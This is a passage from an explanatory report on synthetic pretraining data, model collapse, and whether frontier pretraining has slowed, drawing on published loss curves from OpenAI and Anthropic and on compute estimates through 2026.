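| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The numbers are approximate errors relative to the first model's, and for accumulation they are upper bounds. Keeping the original data provides most of the protection, since a larger synthetic set only slows the growth in error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression and stresses that it holds even if nobody can tell the real data from the synthetic.

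Training on a mixture of human and synthetic text can produce a stable level of error and still give worse results than training on the same amount of human text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found in simplified models that mixing in real data does not eliminate the added error unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also found that the harm is generally greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. These findings can be consistent with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, because *Strong Model Collapse* instead compared each mixture with the same amount of purely real data. A developer who has run out of human text doesn't have that alternative.

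Later theory is more specific about when accumulation works. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse badly despite it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) returns to the normal distribution and argues that accumulation can avoid collapse even if the real share of the data shrinks to zero. Even with accumulation, the image models in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments largely stopped producing glasses and other accessories, though they still produced varied faces.

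Much of the public argument has been about definitions. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and counted eight meanings of "model collapse", from any increase in error to the loss of rare data. Two groups even disagreed about the same chart, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse and the other called it avoiding collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the OPT-125m experiment as reported in a 2023 version of the original paper. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so performance got worse but did not keep deteriorating.

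Two of the four researchers had also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, so they were partly defending their own result. But they seem right about which case is closer to practice. Developers keep their old web archives, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. Developers can also avoid much of the contamination. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), for example, used only web pages archived before 2023. This solution becomes less useful over time, since an archive from 2022 contains nothing about later events, and what people write about those events is now mixed with model-written text on the web. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

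### Mixing rephrased and human text

Synthetic text that developers deliberately add to training data differs from accidental contamination. Kang and colleagues studied deliberate additions by training over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote some of it as clear, encyclopedic prose and some as questions and answers, and also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the same crawl. The researchers trained models on each kind of text alone and in mixtures, then measured loss on unseen human text.

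Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on the original web pages, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rewrites was about 30%. Model-written textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. For small models and budgets, the best share of textbooks was under 5%.

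The speed-up overstates the benefit of synthetic text, because unfiltered Common Crawl is poor training text and a good filter would produce some of the same gain. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to generate the synthetic text. The gain does not seem to come from making the training text resemble the test, since word frequencies in the original crawl were closer to those in the test sets than word frequencies in any of the synthetic data were.

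Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face (2026) used a harder comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and found that rewritten text beat good human text only in some formats. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half carefully filtered web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best ordinary web collection gave a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as maths problems raised this to 15.3 and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.8, but imitating Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1.

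A bigger rewriter did not help much. On the maths problems, the score was 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues also found that the gains levelled off, though at a larger size. Their 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter one did no better. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, the larger rewriters should have done better.

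### Where synthetic exercises level off

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tested exercises instead of rewrites. Their system picked out mathematical web pages, extracted the concepts in them and recombined concepts from different pages into new questions. Other models wrote the answers. The researchers then continued training three existing models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 7.4 million of these exercises, and measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They fitted the results with

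error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D_l represents what the model had already learned about the subject in pretraining. B, β and E have the same roles as in the Chinchilla formula. The table shows the error rates as accuracies, meaning the share of MATH problems answered correctly.

| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy, 3-billion model | Accuracy, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
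| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

This study is the source of the often-quoted finding that gains from synthetic data level off near 300 billion tokens. Its largest training run used 4.5 billion tokens, so the plateau is extrapolated to almost 70 times that amount. The fit also predicts that the smaller model would overtake the larger one at around a trillion tokens, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the extrapolation. The measured results do show steady, predictable gains when models that have already had ordinary pretraining are trained on machine-written exercises in one subject.

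### Can a model outgrow its rewriter?

If synthetic text only passes on what an existing model knows, it can help a small model catch up but can't improve the best models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) raises roughly this objection. It cites work in which text from a teacher model was up to seven times as effective as real text, but the student's performance soon converged to the teacher's.

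Roberts and colleagues tested the limit in two ways. In both, they added the rewritten share of the training text to the Chinchilla formula and counted the compute spent on rewriting toward each run's budget. In the first, they assumed plentiful human text and used rewrites from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The best share of rewrites rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3×10^18 FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10^22. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the larger budget, 33 times beyond the runs used to fit the formula, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction.

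That model had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of 16 text sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Averaged over all 16, its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, against 0.972 for the rewriter and 1.061 for a model trained only on human text. (Measuring loss per byte makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.) So a model that learns from rewritten text can outperform the rewriter on some sources.

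The gain over human text alone was very uneven, though. On C4, a standard collection of ordinary web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference. Computer code alone accounted for a third of the average gain, with its loss falling from 1.106 to 0.694. SmolLM2 had trained on much better code than the human text in this experiment contained. For tests of code and mathematics, the best share of rewrites in the training text reached 100%. In these subjects, the rewrites seem mostly to have carried over knowledge from SmolLM2's training data.

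The other test comes closer to the position of a leading laboratory, which has no better model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through that text, and taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. The rewriter then rewrote the whole collection. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best model trained on the human text alone, even when the human text was repeated. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of rewrites that worked best rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold. On question answering, however, human text alone did slightly better at smaller budgets.

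These results conflict with a projection by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, whose work on repeated text also covered paraphrases. They had SmolLM2 write up to 16 paraphrases of each document and found that the value of paraphrasing falls quickly as models grow. Their fit implies that, at 20 tokens per parameter, adding unlimited paraphrases helps a 600-million-parameter model as much as adding fresh text equal to about 70% of the original dataset. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure is only about 3%. They concluded that paraphrasing is ineffective from 7 billion parameters up. Roberts and colleagues cite their own 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample.

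It is only a partial one, because human text was plentiful in that experiment and much of the gain came in subjects where SmolLM2 had seen better material. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 22-billion-parameter model can get more out of a fixed corpus by paraphrasing it. The test with a fixed corpus stopped at 3 billion parameters, and the projection extends a curve from models of at most 600 million. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, with its generated text giving 3.7 times the effective tokens of plain repetition at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 times at 2 billion. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test on a fixed corpus with a model as large as the leading ones.

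Developers have used synthetic text on a large scale anyway. Niklaus and colleagues note that Nemotron-CC, an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, includes two trillion tokens of rephrased text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token training mix for an open model. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for this mix, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. If all the rephrased web text went into the mix, it made up about a third, close to the share that Kang and colleagues found best. The report shows that a developer was willing to rely on rephrasing for a large training run, but it does not isolate how much the rephrasing contributed.

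### Can a model create information?

The most general objection to synthetic data comes from information theory. Suppose a model learns from a corpus that records some facts about the world, then writes new text. The model learns about the world only through the corpus, so the new text can't contain more information about the world than the corpus does. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Random choices during writing don't help, because they are unrelated to the facts. If no document in the corpus names the mayor of a certain village in 1904, rewriting the corpus a million times won't supply the name, except by luck.

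The theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could work out a large number's prime factors from the number itself, and the best move in every chess position from the rules. A real learner can't do this without a lot of work, so text that sets out the results can teach it a great deal, even though an unlimited reader would find nothing new.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues (2026) try to define precisely how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. They use the shortest description of the dataset that has two parts, a model of its patterns and the information the model fails to predict. The model must run within a fixed computing budget. The amount of information in the first part is the data's epiplexity for that learner. The second part looks random to the learner, whether or not it is. Pure noise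 has almost no epiplexity and a long second part. For a page filled with one repeated letter, both parts are short.

On this measure, computation can increase the useful content of data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A learner given only the simulated prices has to discover the patterns behind them and can learn a good deal by doing so. If it also has the program's source code, there may be little left to discover. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity counts structure of any kind, which may not be useful for a given task.

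*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trains randomly initialised networks without any human text. One network writes small programs, which a computer runs to produce sequences of bytes, and a second network learns to predict those bytes. The first network is rewarded for writing programs at the edge of what the second can currently learn. As compute increased, the second network's loss on human data fell along a predictable curve. This is presumably because human text and program output share some general structure, such as repetition and nesting, that a network can learn from either. A network would still need another source to learn names, dates and the meanings of words.

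A checker adds information in the ordinary sense, because its verdict comes from outside the model. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and a checker identifies the correct one, that selection adds log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits, that the model could not reliably have supplied. Real experiments and reports from users can also add information on questions that no program can settle. A faulty checker also passes on its errors, for instance when a weak set of tests accepts a broken program.

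The two arguments therefore apply to different material. The inequality is decisive for facts that cannot be worked out from the corpus, such as last week's election result, the outcome of an untried chemical reaction or the contents of a private archive. It has little bearing on mathematics and programming, where the rules determine the answers and the hard part is finding them. Rephrasing falls in between, because it adds no new facts but can make a fact easier to learn by stating it several ways. Roberts and colleagues' same-size rewriter is the best evidence for this, since apart from those 1,000 example documents it had seen only the text it rewrote.

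### A multiplier for human text

The evidence supports treating synthetic text as a multiplier on a human corpus, though the size of the multiplier is uncertain. If demand for training text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a multiplier of 3.5 on top of repetition would delay the shortage by about 17 months. Kang and colleagues' factor of 5 to 10 would delay it by roughly two to two and a half years, but that factor would be smaller if measured against well-filtered text. Both estimates assume that gains measured in models of a few billion parameters persist in much larger ones, a point on which the two groups studying paraphrases disagree.

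For general web text, no study here found that training on rephrased or generated text alone clearly beats training on a good mixture of synthetic and human text. Code and mathematics look like exceptions in Roberts and colleagues' runs, but in those cases the model that rewrote the text had been trained on better human material. The pretraining experiments cover only one round of synthetic data and mostly test rephrasing and textbooks, so they don't show how much reasoning traces and checked solutions can add in pretraining. Synthetic text remains weakest on rare knowledge and new facts, because a model cannot write down facts it has never seen.

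## Has pretraining at the leading laboratories slowed down?

By the estimates above, the web in 2024 still held several times more usable text than any laboratory had trained on. But that autumn, reporters began to write that the largest pretraining runs were disappointing the companies paying for them. Outsiders could check this against little except the products, because laboratories rarely publish the losses of their base models. OpenAI published a series of these losses in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, so we can now compare what people said about pretraining with what happened.

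### The reports of late 2024

A newsletter article from that December, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, gathered the evidence for a slowdown. Bloomberg had reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation. The Information had reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Release schedules were consistent with these reports. Google had announced its most recent large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a year before, and Anthropic had removed from its website a promise to release 3.5 Opus "later this year".

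In the same month, Ilya Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because computing power keeps growing while the supply of text is limited to one internet. People who work on regulation soon took up the idea. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were about to write laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

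SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, disputed the reports. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved as much as expected for its size. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had kept the model in-house to write synthetic data and score answers while training the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it may have had little reason to sell the large model if it could move most of that model's ability into a smaller one.

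Neither account included a loss measurement. Both could be true, since a run's loss can match the scaling law's prediction and still disappoint executives who hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI probably thought its big new model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

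GPT-5 followed that summer and seemed to confirm the sceptics' case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI instead used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

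The rival explanation was that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. By You's estimate, the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a higher figure. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger would take about 800,000 H100s for the same period. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to answer users' questions, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. A hundredfold increase every two years requires training compute to grow tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, though that still means growing about fivefold a year.

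Meanwhile, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance, chiefly reinforcement learning (RL) that trains a model to reason at length before answering. If a dollar spent on RL improved a product more than a dollar spent on a larger base model, a company short of chips would sensibly choose RL. Epoch AI's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

Google's experience was also evidence against a plateau. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better post-training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He was describing his own product, however, and Google had not published pretraining loss figures to support his claim.

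If pretraining had reached a plateau, a much larger run should barely have lowered the loss. If companies had only stopped paying for larger runs, loss should have stayed flat in most of the models they sold, dropped in the occasional larger one, and started falling again once they had more chips or better methods.

### What OpenAI measured

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He used them to argue that laboratories should agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor the resulting models well enough. Anthropic replied that loss alone is a poor limit.

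The test text is a sample of OpenAI's own computer code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, it is a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. OpenAI therefore tests every model on the same code. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss.

His post gives rounded values for a few models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists more precise values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which Anthropic cited in its reply. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on the same code and got 0.819, which it described as close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

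| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | little changed from GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | about 0.76 |
| Internal model | unreleased | about 0.73 |

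These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 because code is more predictable than prose, as well as because the models are better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. At 0.91 the figure is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. (These are geometric means, the kind of average that corresponds to the loss.)

The slowdown that sceptics noticed in 2024 was real. The loss of the base models in OpenAI's products fell by less than 0.01 over the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Capabilities kept improving in those years, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on most of its measures sped up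 around the time reasoning models arrived.

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that pretraining has not hit a wall. Its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, so a larger run still improved prediction. The drop was less than half of that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is consistent with both press reports of a smaller step and SemiAnalysis's view that the big models of the time were scaling normally. Although OpenAI had a way to lower the loss, it chose for a while to return to base models with higher losses and used RL to get more capable products from them.

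### The break in February 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the numbers two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, plotted against release dates. In their fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

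The sevenfold figure can mislead because progress before the break was very uneven. Most of the fall came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the loss by 0.08 in a year or less. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year. The pace in 2026 is much faster than that, but at most about twice the pace of the earlier step. It looks like a return to rapid progress after a pause, though the same reduction is probably harder to achieve at a lower loss, because less of what remains is predictable.

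There are also few models after the break, so the next few releases could change the new slope a good deal. If the slope held, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he says that nobody knows the floor for this code and that progress on loss will slow as models approach it. The series doesn't yet show this slowdown.

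### Could the chart be misleading?

The choice of code matters most, because a developer can make a model better at predicting code by training it on more and better code, with little benefit for other kinds of text. Training on Roberts and colleagues' rewritten text, for example, cut the loss on code by more than a third but barely changed it on ordinary web pages. OpenAI had a strong reason to improve its code data, since coding is one of the main uses of these models. Pachocki says he chose the company's codebase because it is the test OpenAI relies on most, and concedes that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Some of the fall in 2026 could therefore come from a shift towards code in the training data. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same series for general text.

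The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but every model predicts the same code. If the sample is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so much of the error cancels when we compare models. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 may be noise, but the fall of about 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 is about 70 times as large. A small sample could still exaggerate the trend if much of it uses a particular style or library that newer models happen to predict well.

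A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, explains the flat stretch better than the fall. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text just as well. If they covered 5% more code on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in the old tokens, and much of the apparent stall after GPT-4 would disappear. thezvi notes that the chart may not correct for the change. But the change can't explain a fall among later models that share a tokeniser. Microsoft treats its score as directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's because the two companies' tokenisers match. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories report loss per byte in future, which would remove the problem.

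Release dates are also an imprecise guide to when pretraining improved, because a company may finish a base model many months before selling anything built on it, and may sell several products built on the same one. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so we can infer little from the gap between their release dates about how quickly pretraining was improving. If OpenAI spent 2025 developing better base models and then released them in quick succession, the chart would show all of that progress in 2026. For example, if the progress that appears over nine months really took 18, the slope after the break would halve to about 0.08 a year, still three and a half times the earlier average. The break in February 2026 is therefore better evidence of when the improvement reached products than of when researchers made it.

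Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Microsoft's result makes an artefact somewhat less likely, since another company's model also reached a low loss on this code. The result isn't a fully independent check, because Microsoft has long had access to OpenAI's technology.

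PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind made a different complaint, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. This is a reason not to treat loss as a measure of ability, but it is not evidence about whether the loss fell.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve is a better check on OpenAI's chart because it comes from a different laboratory and different text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published it beside OpenAI's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

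Loss falls over time on both curves. Anthropic's starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. It has a flat section where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a sharp drop in loss for the November model, which also scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.

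This roughly resembles OpenAI's series, with little change around 2024 and early 2025 and a steep fall in 2026, but the details match less closely. The three Sonnet models are in the same size class and may share a base model. If they do, their equal losses show only that Anthropic did not replace it. The sharp drop in November is based on one model and comes nine months after METR's break in the OpenAI data. Still, a quirk of OpenAI's code sample or tokeniser could not have caused a fall in Anthropic's measurements, so an artefact seems unlikely to explain all of the recent improvement.

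Sebastian Raschka (2026) considers the matter settled. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, written the day OpenAI published its data, he argues that pretraining had never plateaued and had merely become boring while RL got the attention. That is a fair description of what pretraining could do, but "plateau" is a reasonable word for the base models OpenAI was selling between 2023 and late 2025.

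### What caused the fall in 2026?

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though Pachocki adds that AI systems made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. This explanation groups research with compute, but the two work differently. More compute moves a laboratory along an existing scaling curve, at rising cost, while better methods or data shift the curve so that the laboratory reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

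A chart of loss against date can't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. In the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the gap between the loss and its floor. If loss on OpenAI's code follows the same rule, the compute needed to lower it from o3's 0.902 to about 0.76 depends on the floor. Compute alone would have to grow about a hundredfold if the floor is 0.62, about 18-fold if it is 0.5, and only about threefold if it is zero. Because the floor is unknown and the compute behind each model is unpublished, larger runs could account for most of the improvement or for a modest part of it. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute in place of dates, which would show whether the newer models lie on the old curve or below it.

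Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many used far less. GPT-5 would have needed more than ten times that much if OpenAI had kept to its old trend. Anthropic made considerable progress without the enormous training runs that people in 2024 expected the next generation to need, which suggests that its methods and data improved. However, McCandlish was speaking of released models, and the largest recent drop in Anthropic's loss came from an unreleased one.

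In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR looked at causes more directly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited the researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. McCandlish says they also saw test scores for unreleased models. METR measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). It concluded that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

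This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which automation plays the smaller part. The two companies may differ, but the studies also measure different things. The ECI reflects post-training as well as pretraining, and AI may have helped more with post-training. Research and automation also overlap. If a researcher uses an AI agent to run a hundred experiments and finds a better mixture of training text, the improvement could reasonably count as either. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

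METR's finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. The data METR could publish also allow a milder interpretation. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, and found that they fit well with a jump at Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, some of the acceleration was the ordinary benefit of scaling, from a one-off move to a larger model. The remaining speed-up is still within METR's interval.

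Laboratories can also slow pretraining deliberately. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can verify the delay. It accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a postponement in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A gap in the next part of Anthropic's loss curve could therefore reflect a decision to wait, which is another reason to want training dates and compute alongside the losses.

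## What does further scaling cost, and how fast do existing abilities get cheap?

The laboratories' loss curves show how much prediction has improved, but not what improvement costs. The Chinchilla formula estimates the compute needed, which converts roughly into chips, electricity and dollars.

### Halving the reducible loss

The reducible loss is the part above the floor, A/N^α + B/D^β. A developer with a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND has found the best split when moving a little compute from model size to text, or back, no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

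αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. For that to happen, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either into the formula gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, reducible loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.154. Doubling the compute cuts reducible loss by 10%, and using ten times the compute cuts it by 30%. Halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the larger exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

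### Is that a poor bargain?

Toby Ord's essay on the scaling paradox, published by Forethought, gives a much higher figure than 90 for how many times more compute it takes to halve the loss. On Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curve, loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it from 6 to 3 takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Most of the difference arises because Ord halves the whole loss, while the factor of 90 halves only the part above the floor. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's whole loss, because its predicted loss was 1.94 and the floor is 1.69.

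Ord also points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He says that in most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and that needing such an increase repeatedly would be a sign that the approach scales badly. He calls the scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

Ord's arithmetic holds, but whether scaling is a poor bargain depends on how much a small fall in loss is worth to the model's users. Ord allows that financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures. He thinks the scaling laws impressed Sutskever and Amodei because a large company could afford to scale up thousands of times and the possible prize included a large share of all human labour. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that as models near the loss floor, smaller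 reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in ability. Its evidence is that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to one with a loss of about 0.76. This is a single case, reported by the developer, and the model had also been through post-training.

An older forecast shows how hard it is to predict the cost of an ability from compute alone. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as computing budgets grew. In its projection, the pass rate rose from about 65% at $10 million to 75% at $100 million, but only to 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. Record pass rates were already above those figures when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

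Revenue roughly measures how much buyers value the gains. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Revenue has therefore recently grown faster than compute, which is Ord's condition for increasing returns. This test is generous to scaling, because revenue is not profit and much of what customers paid for came from better methods and reinforcement learning (RL).

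### How large are the largest runs?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2×10^25 FLOP. Fourfold growth each year for three years would bring that to about 1.3×10^27. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took about 10^27. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes his guess and notes that it roughly matches Epoch AI's longer trend. However, it found no reliable compute figures for recent models to check either the guess or the trend against.

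Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are well below that line. McCandlish disclosed that they each took less than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that covers RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who follows training compute closely, replied there that because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, Mythos and Fable could have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks some earlier Opus models were under the limit. If so, Anthropic was selling near-frontier models trained with less than a thirteenth of the compute on the trend line.

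Anthropic had expected to spend more by then. Willison (2025) reproduces a note in which the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, "though future models will be much bigger". Later models may well be several times larger and still under 10^26 FLOP, but the increase was smaller than Anthropic had implied.

The disclosure also matters for regulation, because 10^26 FLOP is a common legal threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on that number alone could miss quite capable models. He said Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June. He expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He can't verify this, since the other labs keep their figures secret.

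### Chips, power and money

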